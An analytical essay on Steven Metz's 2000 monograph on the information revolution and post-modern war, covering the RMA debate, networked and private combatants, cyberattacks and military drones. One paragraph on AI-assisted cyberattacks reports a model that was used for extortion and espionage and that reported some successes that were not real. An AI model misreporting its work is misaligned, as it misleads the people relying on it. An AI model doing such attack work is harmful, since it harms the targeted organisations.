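# Steven Metz's "Armed Conflict in the 21st Century" and the information revolution in warfare

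## The 2000 study and the military debate it entered

*Armed Conflict in the 21st Century* (2000) is a monograph by Steven Metz on how the information revolution, meaning cheap computing and global digital networks, would change war. Metz wrote it at the Strategic Studies Institute, a research body within the US Army War College, which teaches senior officers. He argued that official American thinking about future war might be too narrow. Planners expected computers, sensors and guided weapons to make the armed forces better at their existing work, but Metz thought the same technology would also change who fights, with what and for what effect. He used the term "post-modern war" for armed conflict reshaped by the information revolution and global interconnection.

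In 2000 Metz was an analyst at the institute and a research professor of national security at the War College. He had a doctorate in political science from Johns Hopkins University and had taught at the Air War College and the Army's Command and General Staff College. A longer version of the study's abstract describes him as one of the earliest analysts of the strategic side of the changes then under way in warfare. He had been publishing on those changes for at least six years.

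Metz's 113-page study is dated April 2000 on its title page but 1 March 2000 on the publisher's web page. In the foreword, Douglas Lovelace, the institute's interim director, called it "conceptual and speculative" because it dealt with the future. That autumn Metz also published *The Next Twist of the RMA* (2000), a fourteen-page companion article in *Parameters*, the War College's quarterly. The two texts share an outlook but are not interchangeable. The publisher's abstract and a review by Tagarev, *The Information Revolution and Post-Modern Warfare* (2000), outline the study's argument. The detailed reasoning about stages of military revolution comes from the companion article.

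### The revolution in military affairs

Metz was joining a debate about the "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), a sudden large gain in military effectiveness when new technology, methods and organisation change together. On this view, warfare mostly develops in small steps but occasionally jumps, and the states that master the new way of fighting gain an advantage over the rest. *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010) describes two such jumps in the twentieth century. The first produced armoured warfare, strategic bombing and the aircraft carrier, all mature by the Second World War. The second brought the atomic bomb and the ballistic missile, and was complete by the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity with the United States.

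Soviet officers saw signs of another jump before the Americans did. According to *The Revolution in Military Affairs and Conflict Short of War* (1994), which Metz wrote with James Kievit, an Army lieutenant colonel and colleague at the institute, Soviet analysts under Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov began writing about it in the late 1970s. As Marxists, they already believed that history moves by revolutions, so the idea came easily to them. In the companion article, Metz compares the Soviets to Marx rather than Lenin because they had the theory but lacked both the technology and the capacity to reorganise their forces around it.

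For Americans, the proof came with the Gulf War of 1991. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, recalls that people were impressed by the precision weapons that disabled Iraqi command and control, the satellite navigation that let American armoured divisions cross a trackless desert and surprise the Republican Guard, and the ground fighting that lasted only about 100 hours. Money also played a part. Metz and Kievit (1995), in *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, point out that American strategy called for fighting two regional wars at nearly the same time with a rapidly shrinking force, and that getting more effect at lower cost had become an "obsession".

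Andrew Marshall supported the idea of military revolutions inside the Pentagon, where he had run the Office of Net Assessment, a small internal think tank that looks 20 to 30 years ahead, since 1973. In the companion article, Metz credits Marshall and a few others with turning the idea from a fringe one into the foundation of the military's thinking about the future within about a decade. The others include the analysts Andrew Krepinevich and Eliot Cohen and Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Owens contributed the concept of a "system of systems", a network that could identify, track and destroy targets across a whole theatre of war or even the globe.

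These people did not all mean the same thing by "revolution". Under Krepinevich's definition, which Metz and Kievit quote, new technology has to enter a significant number of military systems, and armed forces have to combine it with new operational concepts and new organisation, until their combat potential rises dramatically, often tenfold or more. A defence ministry with enough money and imagination could more or less carry out such a revolution by itself. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler thought a military revolution happens only when a whole civilisation changes, and the army with it, so no ministry could carry one out alone. They counted just two in history, the agricultural and the industrial. Metz's argument in 2000 leans towards the Tofflers' view.

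The official American version leaned the other way. It was set out mainly in *Joint Vision 2010* and *Joint Vision 2020*, the military's plans for its future forces. As Metz describes the official view in the companion article, war would still mostly mean state militaries manoeuvring against each other and using firepower to break the enemy's will. Professional soldiers, set apart from civilians by their skills and ethos, would still do the fighting. A network of sensors would give American commanders a clear view of the battlefield that their opponents lacked. If those opponents also had precision weapons, as *Joint Vision 2010* expected many states to, then stealth, dispersion and speed would protect the Americans.

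### What Metz thought the planners had missed

Metz's argument starts from the confidence behind those plans. According to the publisher's abstract, defence leaders had concluded that the United States could "master or control" the revolution, provided it developed the right technology, concepts and organisations. In the companion article's blunter account, this meant that new information technology, materials, fuels and guidance systems would let armed forces "do the things that they've always done", only better.

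The information revolution was also changing life outside the armed forces. The abstract lists political, social, ethical and strategic effects alongside the technological ones. In the study, Metz writes that interconnection disperses power and knowledge and weakens the frameworks that used to give people an identity and restrain their behaviour. The companion article gives more concrete cases. Audiences far from a war can watch it and press their governments about it, which makes force harder to use. Ideas and technology spread faster, so the elites of poor countries can acquire advanced equipment, and many militaries will become advanced in a few chosen fields. Metz does not claim to know whether economic pressure on a hostile state would work better, because every economy has more ties that others can threaten, or worse, because a state with many ties can shift its business from one to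 another.

So a country that plans only for better versions of its existing forces leaves itself exposed. The official programme had grown out of particular conditions, which the companion article lists, including allies who accepted American leadership and hostile authoritarian states that still fought with Soviet-style equipment. Metz asks whether those conditions will last. Opponents who expected to face the forces of *Joint Vision* would have good reason to buy whatever fooled or destroyed American sensors. Metz remarks that in a motto of the time, "If we can find it, we can kill it", the first clause may be the more important. "Armed Conflict in the 21st Century" warns that underestimating the revolution, or missing its second-order effects, could endanger American security.

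Metz's argument is more modest than it first appears, because he wants insurance against a different future and does not say that the planners were wrong to want better sensors and missiles. In the companion article he says the conservative view is "important and necessary, but may not be adequate". That general argument is hard to disagree with and, for the same reason, hard to test, but the particular changes he thought likely can be tested. The abstract names several: networked enemies, "multidimensional asymmetry" (asymmetry meaning acting, organising or thinking differently from an opponent to gain an advantage or exploit a weakness), private security forces, robots, nonlethal weapons and nanotechnology.

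A chapter in the collection *Strategic Appraisal: The Changing Role of Information in Warfare* reaches much the same conclusion as Metz by starting from society's needs. If the information revolution changes what a society needs to be protected from, the military's hardest task will be learning new missions, and fitting new technology to the old ones will matter less.

Metz went further by drawing consequences for the institution that employed him. Tagarev reports that the study sorts wars into formal, informal and "gray area" kinds, and widens the usual ideas of speed and precision to include political decisions and psychological effects. Metz suggests that the division into army, navy and air force may not suit the world a few decades on, and that it might be better to organise forces by type of conflict. He also proposes reconsidering the separation between officers and enlisted personnel,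 since successful businesses of the information age had flattened their hierarchies. On Tagarev's reading, the theme running through the book is how to manage change continuously. Armed forces that lack the will to anticipate change will change only after a defeat. Metz accepted that, for the near future, the US military might be the only state force capable of post-modern warfare.

### A conservative phase and a radical one

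In the companion article, Metz divides the revolution into two phases and places the US military of 2000 in the first, a search for speed and knowledge through digital technology. He calls this phase conservative, though he admits that a "conservative revolution" is an odd notion. Its operational ideas would have been familiar to George Patton or Heinz Guderian, the American and German tank commanders of the Second World War. The second phase, which he thought was "at best, only beginning", would change the way of fighting and perhaps war itself.

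Metz counts even exotic equipment as new technology used in old ways if it serves a traditional purpose. He cites a prediction by the writer James Adams that soldiers will carry tiny scout aircraft in their backpacks and receive intelligence from sensors disguised as blades of grass. Metz says these soldiers would still be doing what scouts have always done. His example of radical thinking is Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Libicki argued that the advantage in war was passing from a few large, complex systems to "the small and the many", cheap devices in huge numbers. A military that accepted this would have to give up the American habit of buying ever more capable and expensive machines in ever smaller quantities.

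Metz's history of the first phase also undercuts the planners' belief in control. After Vietnam, a group of Army generals set out to restore the service's morale and effectiveness. They produced AirLand Battle, a doctrine that combined new technology with fast manoeuvre. He thinks its lasting effect was a habit of self-criticism, which prepared the Army for much larger changes than the generals had intended. He compares them to the American colonists of 1775, who took up arms to recover old rights and ended up destroying the old political order.

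### The earlier studies with James Kievit

Metz had been uneasy about deliberate revolutions for some time. In 1994 he was a specialist in "military operations other than war", and his study with Kievit that year concerned terrorism, insurgency, drug trafficking and peace enforcement. Metz and Kievit found it ironic that American strategists had adopted Marx's belief that people who understand a revolution can engineer it, just as Marxism collapsed. They thought the RMA held great promise for conventional war, but that its risks, costs and unintended consequences might outweigh its benefits in small conflicts. They saw good reasons to limit it deliberately in those conflicts, and wrote an imaginary history of American efforts in them during the first decade of the twenty-first century to show some of the dangers.

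Metz and Kievit had concerns about real technology. One proposal was to give every American in a dangerous country an electronic locator so that the military could find and evacuate them in a crisis. Kidnappers would find an implant under the skin harder to remove, but Metz and Kievit noted that some terrorists might cut out the part of the hostage's body that held it. They also saw wider obstacles. No powerful institution was pushing for technology designed for small wars, there was little money for it, and some of it might offend American values. Enemies would probably attack public support for the intervention rather than try to match American equipment.

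The 1995 study was a broader survey. Metz and Kievit identified four kinds of change in the current revolution:

- Stand-off strike, or hitting targets precisely from a long distance. Accuracy had traditionally fallen as range increased, and new technology was loosening that link.
- Better command, control and intelligence, which would let commanders run more complex operations and strike across a whole theatre at once.
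- Information warfare, aimed at an enemy's means of collecting, processing and sharing information. Analysts had not agreed whether this was a support for conventional attack or a way of fighting in its own right.
- Nonlethality, the use of devices such as foams, glues, acoustic weapons and high-power microwaves to disable people or equipment without killing. American peacekeeping forces were already carrying early versions in 1995.

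The same 1995 study describes an early form of the two phases and attributes it to most analysts in the field, so the distinction predates the companion article. In this version the phases are largely lists of equipment and capabilities, with stealth, satellite positioning and "smart" weapons in the first and robotics, nanotechnology and cyberdefence in the second. By 2000 Metz was saying that social, political, economic and psychological changes were a more important sign of the second phase than technological ones.

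Metz and Kievit acknowledged that pursuing the RMA vigorously might not work against the most likely or most dangerous enemies, would provoke countermeasures, could tempt the United States to rely too much on force, and might cause trouble with allies. But they judged the reasons in favour "even more pressing", including greater effectiveness against mid-level opponents, stronger deterrence and the risk of stumbling into inferiority without it. They complained that Americans were discussing what the new forces could do and neglecting what they should do.

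### Colin Gray's reservations

Colin Gray, a strategist who followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, doubted that the RMA deserved so much excitement. He explained his reservations in the *Naval War College Review* in 1996, and Wirtz has since revisited them. Gray granted that information technology might change the character of war, meaning how people conduct it, but denied that it would change war's nature, which for Clausewitz was an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will. He thought the enthusiasts dwelt on technology and ignored war as a political and social institution. They also focused on "making a better job of waging Desert Storm", the 1991 campaign against Iraq, when many observers expected future conflicts to be low-intensity ones in which precision strike would play only a supporting part. Gray also argued that any advantage from the RMA would not last, because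 opponents adapt to tactics that have worked, commercial technology spreads quickly, and a force that depends on information suffers badly when someone interrupts it.

Metz had anticipated much of this. The 1994 study raised the problem of small wars two years before Gray's article, and the 1995 study warned of countermeasures. The 2000 study's main complaint, that official thinking gave too little attention to politics and society, is close to Gray's. But Gray inferred from it that the RMA would matter less than its advocates claimed, whereas Metz thought the changes would go deeper than the advocates had noticed.

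Some of Gray's objections therefore still apply to Metz. Gray warned against assuming that 2006 would be like 1996 "only more so", and Metz is open to that charge because he reasons from the trends of the 1990s, even though he often says "may" and "could". Gray had not changed his mind five years after Metz's study. In *Parameters*, Gray (2005) questioned American confidence in an information-led transformation, citing German planners who had arguably prepared their forces for the wrong kind of war.

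Metz and Gray disagreed about the nature of war, at least judging by the companion article, where Metz says the second phase may transform it. The study is more guarded. It holds that interconnection alters the intensity, scope, methods and rules of war, but that the result is still recognisably war. The two also differed about soldiers. Gray quoted the American admiral J. C. Wylie, for whom the final arbiter in war was "the man on the scene with the gun". In the companion article, Metz grants that the skill of soldiers and their leaders will continue to decide wars for the medium term, but suggests that weapons that act directly on enemy leaders and decision-makers could later make mass armies obsolete.

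## New combatants and attacks on infrastructure

Metz sorts wars by who fights them. Formal wars are fought between states, informal wars have at least one side that is not a state, and gray area wars mix warfare with organised crime. The Gulf War of 1991 was formal. In their 1997 essay *A New Epoch—and Spectrum—of Conflict*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt describe conflicts that fit the other two categories, although they do not use Metz's terms. Chechen separatists, "organized more like clans than corps", drove back the Russian army in an informal war. Colombian drug traffickers built cross-border businesses protected by paramilitary forces, which is close to what Metz meant by a gray area enemy.

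Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 fits Metz's types of conflict badly. *Out of the Shadows* (Porter, 2023) recounts that Russia took the peninsula quickly and with few casualties, using disguised troops while officially denying its role, and covertly armed secessionists in eastern Ukraine. The war was formal because one state was taking land from another, but also informal because it involved secessionists. Eight years later the same conflict became an open invasion, so Metz's types describe a stage of a conflict better than the whole of it.

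Crimea is also a standard example of the "gray zone", a later term easily confused with Metz's. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (2016) defines gray zone conflict as coercion that a state deliberately keeps below the threshold of open war. It need not involve crime. Metz's usage is nearer to that of Ward (1995), who applied the phrase in *Gray Area Phenomena* to the joining of drug trafficking, terrorism and street gangs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2011) took up the same idea without the label, arguing that crime on a large enough scale, taking control of territory away from states, was producing "a new kind of warfare". The meaning of "postmodern" has also changed. Ehrhart (2016), in *Postmoderne Kriegführung*, uses it for irregular methods employed by states, whereas Metz was at least as interested in nonstate actors.

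### Networked enemies

Metz expected post-modern wars to involve "loose networks of nonstate organizations, some political or ideological in orientation". Dickson quotes this passage from the study in a 2004 review essay, *War in (Another) New Context*. Arquilla and Ronfeldt had already explained why networks might do well. Cheap communication lets every member of a group contact every other, so the group can coordinate without a chain of command. Terrorists and criminals can organise like this more easily than professional armies, which have to keep a hierarchy at their core. Arquilla and Ronfeldt predicted that traditional hierarchies would lose "many battles as well as entire wars" to networked opponents.

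Al-Qaeda seemed to prove them right within a year and a half of Metz's study. On 11 September 2001, nineteen men killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. In *Future Warfare*, Metz (2020) wrote that a small group of al-Qaeda leaders had distracted the United States from its pursuit of a high-tech revolution.

The September 11 attacks were less networked than Metz's forecast suggests. Al-Qaeda's leaders chose the hijackers and supplied the money from Afghanistan, where the Taliban government protected them. Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, was most powerful when it held cities and collected taxes like a state. The Taliban, who outlasted the Americans and retook Kabul in 2021, had a recognised leader and a shadow government in the provinces. Metz was right that non-state enemies would dominate American wars for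 two decades, but the evidence that they won because they were loose networks is much weaker.

### The dimensions of asymmetry

Metz's networked enemies would not try to match American forces tank for tank, which is where asymmetry comes in. He set out its dimensions in detail nine months after the study, in a separate report for the Army. Metz and Johnson (2001), in *Asymmetry and U.S. Military Strategy*, thought most official definitions simply listed whatever threatened the United States at the time. One from 1998 amounted to not "fighting fair". Their own definition covers any difference that helps either side, including one that wins it the initiative or more freedom of action. On this definition, American training and technology are as asymmetric as a suicide bomb. Asymmetry can vary in several ways:

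- It can be positive, meaning an advantage one side uses, or negative, meaning a difference that an opponent could turn into a threat.
- It can be short-term or long-term. Blitzkrieg succeeded for a year or two, until the Soviets learned to counter it.
- It can be deliberate or accidental. Irregular fighters often just fight in the way they know. Metz and Johnson think the distinction matters because an enemy who has chosen asymmetry on purpose will probably adapt more.
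- It can carry low or high risk. Superior training is expensive but safe, while terrorism is cheap and may harden the victim's resolve.
- It can stand alone or accompany conventional methods. The combination is generally stronger. A conventional North Vietnamese army, and not the Viet Cong guerrillas, finally overthrew South Vietnam.
- It can be material or psychological. The Mongols had better training and leadership than their enemies, and made further use of their reputation for fierceness.

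The remark about terrorism came eight months before the attacks of September 2001 and describes their aftermath well. Al-Qaeda had an enormous effect at little cost, then the American response drove it from its base in Afghanistan within months.

### Private armies

Metz also expected states to lose their near-monopoly on organised force to companies. According to Tagarev's review, *The Information Revolution and Post-Modern Warfare*, Metz thought a country might prepare for post-modern war without a large peacetime military, because corporate armies and intelligence services could supply the personnel when needed. He had raised the idea before in *Strategic Horizons* (1997), which describes five security systems that might exist from 2030 onwards. One is a world of economic warfare, in which powerful international security firms do what state militaries "cannot or will not".

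The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, is the obvious test. It appeared in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and went on to fight in Syria, Libya and several other African countries, often while Moscow denied any connection. In 2022 and 2023 it recruited tens of thousands of prisoners and led the assault on the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, so it did provide extra troops when Russia needed them. But it was not independent of the Russian state. In June 2023 its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent his men towards Moscow in a mutiny that lasted about a day. President Putin then said that the state had fully funded Wagner. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny, and the defence ministry took over much of what was left of the group.

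American experience was less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. In 2004 a crowd in Fallujah, Iraq, celebrated around the bodies of four American contractors, and Dickson treats the broadcast of those images as the start of the events that brought US Marines into the city. Hiring private guards had not kept the state out of the fight. Metz wanted military thinkers to work out in advance how corporate forces would affect policy and legitimacy, and that advice has held up better than the picture of firms substituting for armies.

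### A gendarmerie, and services for each type of war

Metz suggested that an American national gendarmerie, a police force with military organisation like those of France and Italy, might be justified because gray area enemies are too well armed for ordinary police and too criminal for an army. Tagarev reports that it would work in alliance with similar forces abroad, since its enemies would operate through a global economy. The United States has not created one. Five European countries agreed in 2004 to set up a joint gendarmerie force, but intended it for crises and peace missions.

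Metz's other suggestion, to organise the armed forces by type of conflict, has not been adopted either. The only service the United States has added since 2000, the Space Force, is responsible for a place, as the navy and the air force are. One good reason to hesitate is that conflicts change type. A service specialising in informal war would have studied eastern Ukraine closely in 2014 and then had to hand the problem to another service in 2022. Metz and Johnson's point that capable opponents combine methods raises the same difficulty.

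Metz was wary of going too far in this direction. In September 2000 he assessed a strategy that would have shifted money from open battle to counterterrorism, homeland defence and urban operations. Metz (2000), in *American Strategy*, saw the main risk as "guessing wrong", since the United States might spend heavily preparing for an enemy who never appeared. He also thought that neglecting large wars could make them more likely, and concluded that it was probably too early to adopt the strategy. His judgement looked poor after the September 11 attacks a year later, but has looked much better since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

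### The case for strategic information warfare

Strategic information warfare means attacking a country's computer-dependent infrastructure to coerce or defeat it. In the companion article, Metz presents it as a possible way to win without first beating the enemy's armed forces. It could support an ordinary military campaign by making it harder for the enemy to mobilise. It could also be used alone, though he thought this was more likely to be a series of raids to punish or coerce than a sustained campaign for outright victory. American leaders might prefer it to bombing a future Iraq or Serbia because they would expect less political opposition.

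Metz had serious doubts about strategic information warfare, which he called "simply a theory," and said that the technology to wage it did not exist. Press reports conflicted on whether the United States had tried it against Serbia in 1999. According to some, it attacked the Serbian command network and telephone system. According to others, it held back, partly because nobody could predict how the effects would spread and commanders might face war crimes charges. Metz observed that information warfare was less lethal than conventional force but also less precise. He still predicted that states and groups capable of it would probably try it until someone proved it ineffective, because it looked promising and less risky than other kinds of conflict.

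That prediction was correct, and the technology existed within a decade. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has confirmed this. Metz's argument can therefore be checked against real attacks, which support some of its premises better than others.

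During the Second World War, Germany and Japan softened the effects of bombing by dispersing their factories. Metz argued in the companion article that modern economies are so tightly linked that destroying a few key components, especially in communications and power grids, could bring down the whole system. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Neither outage spread to the rest of the country.

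NotPetya is better evidence for Metz's expectation that linked systems would carry harm a long way. Russian military intelligence released the destructive software in Ukraine in June 2017, and within hours it reached companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, which had to rebuild much of its computer network. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. However, the harm was expensive disruption, from which the companies recovered.

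Metz reasoned that states dominated industrial-age war because only they could afford the troops and equipment. If a "handful of computers" and civilian skills were enough, many other organisations might join in, and companies might even fight each other in online gang wars. Criminals have done real damage. In 2021 a ransom attack led the operator of the Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the eastern United States, to shut it down for several days. But governments carried out Stuxnet, the Ukrainian blackouts and NotPetya. Getting into a computer may be cheap, but causing a chosen physical effect has usually taken intelligence work and preparation that few private groups can afford.

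AI may be changing this, since it supplies skilled labour. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025, it described an espionage campaign by a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, which attacked about thirty targets and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in at a handful of decisions, although some of the successes the model reported were not real. The attacks were for theft, extortion and spying, not to collapse an economy. Later models are more capable, so these cases are best read as a lower limit on what attackers can do. They support Metz on cost but are less clear on equality, because a state can use the same tools as a lone criminal and has more people to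 direct them.

**The attacker can stay hidden.** Metz imagined a string of breakdowns that American leaders did not recognise as an attack until an official told the President that the country was at war with an unknown enemy. Something similar to those unrecognised breakdowns happened at Natanz, where the Iranians were losing centrifuges before anyone outside had identified Stuxnet. Concealment does not seem to last, though, which roughly fits Metz's claim only that the source could stay hidden "at least for a while". The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya after about eight months. When hackers disabled a satellite network used by Ukraine's military, about an hour before the invasion of February 2022, Western governments named Russia in less than three months.

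Metz's doubts have held up better than his premises. He asked whether losing banks and transport would "crush the will of a people or steel it", and pointed out that everyone who had tried concerted strategic bombing had underestimated the enemy's willpower. Ukraine has since gone on fighting despite both cyberattacks and bombing. In December 2023, hackers cut off the country's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers, for several days. Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to the power grid than cyberattacks have.

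NotPetya also bore out Metz's worry about control, since it damaged companies in many countries that had nothing to do with the war, and some in Russia. The main counterexample is Stuxnet, which spread to many other computers but did its physical damage at its intended target, Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It was also the kind of raid Metz had thought most likely, a substitute for an air strike. But it only delayed Iran, which replaced the centrifuges and continued enriching uranium. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz.

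Arquilla and Ronfeldt had warned in 1997 against reducing future conflict to attacks on infrastructure. They thought that events in the physical world would generally matter more, and that combatants might prefer to keep the internet running to organise and spread their views.

### Is post-modern war really different?

Dickson, who taught at the Joint Forces Staff College, objected in his 2004 review essay that Metz's post-modern war differed little from modern war. Metz still expects armed forces to use information for greater speed and precision. Dickson believed that a new era had begun, in which people no longer share a belief in objective truth and can take up or drop identities as they please. His evidence came from Afghanistan and Iraq, where soldiers took off their uniforms and hid among the population. American commanders had beaten the regular armies easily, but could then find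 no central source of enemy strength to attack, and speed was little help against an enemy who could wait.

Dickson has a point about the label "post-modern", which makes mercenaries, bandits and rebels sound new when all three are much older than the computer. But his own examples aren't new either. Guerrillas hid among civilians long before anyone doubted objective truth, so we may not need a new epoch to explain them. An enemy who refuses to hurry is also an example of what Metz meant by asymmetry, since Metz and Johnson list different "time perspectives" among its forms. Metz's smaller claim can at least be tested against events.

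### The return of open war between states

Porter's objection is more damaging. Porter argues that for two decades many officers and scholars assumed future war would be ambiguous and mostly hidden, with information and proxies mattering more than troops and ammunition. Then Russia invaded Ukraine with the largest force it had deployed since 1945 and called up 300,000 more men. By early 2023 Ukraine was firing 5,000 to 6,000 artillery shells a day, and Russia 20,000 to 30,000. Porter thinks the forecasters failed because they forgot that war is political and intensifies when the stakes rise. Some assumed that the tools of globalisation determined the form of war, and others that the relative calm of American dominance would continue.

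Parts of Porter's criticism apply to Metz, although Porter's main examples are a British general's 2009 speech, a 2017 essay and a 2019 book. The 2000 study attributes changes in war to interconnection. In a later article, *Asymmetric Warfare and the Future of the West*, Metz says that asymmetric conflict has become important again because war between major powers is unlikely. Porter attacks nearly the same assumption.

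Metz was more careful than Porter's targets, however. In the companion article, he says that if a large war between states broke out in the first decade or so of the century, its opening battles might resemble the Somme or Verdun. In *Strategic Horizons* he thought the likeliest future was a world in three tiers. The richest states would not fight each other, the poorest would suffer constant violence, and the middle states, most of which had industrial economies and traditional armies, would occasionally go to war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits that middle tier reasonably well. Two years before the invasion, Metz expected future conflict to have both conventional and hybrid dimensions. But he had described five futures, which weakens this defence because he had a good chance of being right about one of them.

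Another possible reply is that the war in Ukraine is an exception. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Great Power Competition, Irregular Warfare, and the Gray Zone* argues that open war between rival powers is so costly and dangerous that they will probably keep competing below that level, as they did during the Cold War. That may well be true of most conflicts. Porter answers that a theory of future war is of little use if it leaves out the largest war in a generation, and that believing this theory left Western countries short of weapons when that war began.

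## Robots and the decision to kill

Porter cites the war in Ukraine as evidence against the forecasters, but it also partly supports Metz, because small, cheap drones now cause most of the casualties there. Metz gave his detailed forecast about robots in the companion article. He expected them to start with dangerous or tedious jobs, such as carrying casualties out under fire, clearing mines, fighting fires, scouting, and working where someone has used nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Robots that fight would come later, and land combat would take longest because the ground is much harder for an autonomous machine to operate on than air, space or sea. He thought battlefield robots would have to be "orders of magnitude" smarter than those that load and move supplies.

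Events have followed that order fairly closely. American drones scouted over Bosnia in the 1990s, and one fired missiles in combat over Afghanistan in 2001. Ukrainian drone boats attacked Russian warships at Sevastopol in 2022. On land, the US Army sent a few SWORDS robots with machine guns to Iraq in 2007. According to a speech published by Clingendael (2016), a Dutch institute of international relations, SWORDS and its successor could navigate by satellite, but a human operator had to fire the gun. It was December 2024 before a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions, near the village of Lyptsi, with ground robots and drones and no infantry.

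Metz gave no dates for these developments, saying only that combat robots would take "some time". Congress, by contrast, set a goal in 2000 that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The armed forces missed both targets. Metz's vagueness kept him from a similar miss, but it also makes his forecast hard to test.

### Libicki's three stages

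Metz's most radical material on robots comes from the RAND analyst Martin Libicki, whose *The Mesh and the Net* (1994) describes three stages in the rise of "the small and the many".

In popup warfare, both sides would stay hidden most of the time, come out briefly to move or shoot, and then "scurry into the background". This needs only 1990s technology, once many states own precision weapons. American planners were counting on stealth to protect their forces, but Libicki doubted it would work for anything large enough to hold a person.

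The mesh is a web of sensors that lets its owner find any target worth attacking. Libicki expected the technology to be available within about twenty years, for use against an enemy with factories but poor information systems. Metz notes that this stage largely matches the official American vision.

Fire ant warfare follows when enemies learn to attack the mesh itself. If the mesh consists of a few large, expensive platforms, losing one leaves a hole in it, so Libicki would build it from millions of small, moderately priced parts. Robots that are easily spared and can each do very little would swarm onto a large, complex weapon, as ants do onto a bigger animal.

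Cost matters as much as redundancy. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes a helicopter that cost 47,500 times as much as the drone that destroyed it. The pilot of an FPV ("first-person view") drone steers by live video from the drone. That was a lucky shot, so a 2024 estimate quoted by Wirtz may be a better guide. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, estimated that ten $500 drones could immobilise a $10 million tank. Even if it took a hundred, the drones would cost only $50,000.

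### Ten million drones

Ukraine has tested the idea on a scale that Metz did not describe. Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* that in July 2026 President Zelensky put annual output at 10 million drones of all kinds, with a target of 20 million. Later that month, Zakharchenko (2026), in *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*, put expected output of FPV attack drones at 6 to 7 million for the year. In late November, the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна gave a higher estimate of 8 or 9 million in *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that the state procurement agency's deliveries had grown to almost 3.7 times their 2025 level.

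The effect on soldiers is harder to measure. In early 2025 the Ukrainian legislator Roman Kostenko estimated that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties in both armies. No comparable share is available for 2026, but Ukraine's defence ministry attributed 302,000 Russian casualties to its drones between January and 25 October, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The ministry has video of every strike, but the count comes from only one side, and Ukrainian units have a reason to overcount because they earn points for confirmed hits that they can exchange for equipment.

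The totals for full months ranged from about 26,000 in February to 34,000 in March and rose little over the year, even though Ukraine was buying far more drones than before. One possible reason is that Russian soldiers have become harder to find. Russian assaults used to involve groups of 30 to 50, and РБК-Україна credits the number of drones with changing that. By 2025 infantry often crept forward in twos and threes. This is close to popup warfare, and it has helped keep the front nearly still.

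Fire ant warfare has not arrived, however, because most of these drones don't work together. Each usually has its own pilot. In 2025 some Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate attacks by groups of drones, typically three at a time. Libicki was right that there would be many cheap machines, but networks of them acting together are still at an early stage.

Another reason for Wirtz's caution about drones is that a modern army with good jamming, drone-killing drones and well-coordinated tanks, infantry and artillery might break through before the drones had much effect. Reports from the front indicate that drones work better alongside artillery fire, because the shells disrupt jamming and air defences and make infantry take cover. This evidence suggests that small, numerous weapons such as drones add to older weapons but do not yet replace them.

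Ground robots are far less common than flying drones. Ukraine planned to field about 15,000 in 2025, mainly to carry supplies and wounded soldiers. That July, one of its brigades reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to robots and drones with no Ukrainian infantry present. Flying drones avoid the difficulty Metz saw in land combat, since they can kill a soldier from above without crossing a ditch.

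They also contradict part of his sequence. Metz listed casualty evacuation among the early jobs, but Ukraine had been using attack drones for years by the time ArmyInform announced, in October 2026, that it was the first country to develop dedicated casualty-evacuation drones. A rescue drone has to lift a person and bring them back alive, while an attack drone only has to carry a small charge one way. Metz ranked jobs by how much intelligence they need, and may have underrated the importance of weight and distance.

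In the companion article, Metz rightly expected most of the progress in robotics to happen in the private sector. StrategyPage's *Daily Drone Destruction* (2026) traces Ukraine's drones to engineers, entrepreneurs, hobbyists and builders of model aircraft. Metz was less right about who would benefit. He ended the article by claiming that "no people are better at mastering technology than Americans", but in 2026 the Pentagon admitted that its drone production was far behind Ukraine's.

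### Assassins the size of a grain of sand

Some of the companion article is much more speculative. Metz imagines killer robots as small as a grain of sand that could find "the future Saddam Husseins of the world" without harming anyone around them. War might then become a contest between groups of leaders, "a sport for elites", as it was in parts of the Middle Ages and the eighteenth century. He saw that this would force Americans to rethink their rules on assassination. He counts only three known attempts on enemy commanders during the Second World War, including the shooting down of Admiral Yamamoto's plane.

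He also describes a robotic "tick" that would cling to a tank and report on it or sabotage it, and camera-carrying dogs, rats, birds or insects that an operator would steer through an implant. Nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom, is further off still. Metz cites the analyst Lonnie Henley, who suggests that combining it with molecular biology could produce germ weapons that attack only chosen targets and stay inactive until they receive a signal.

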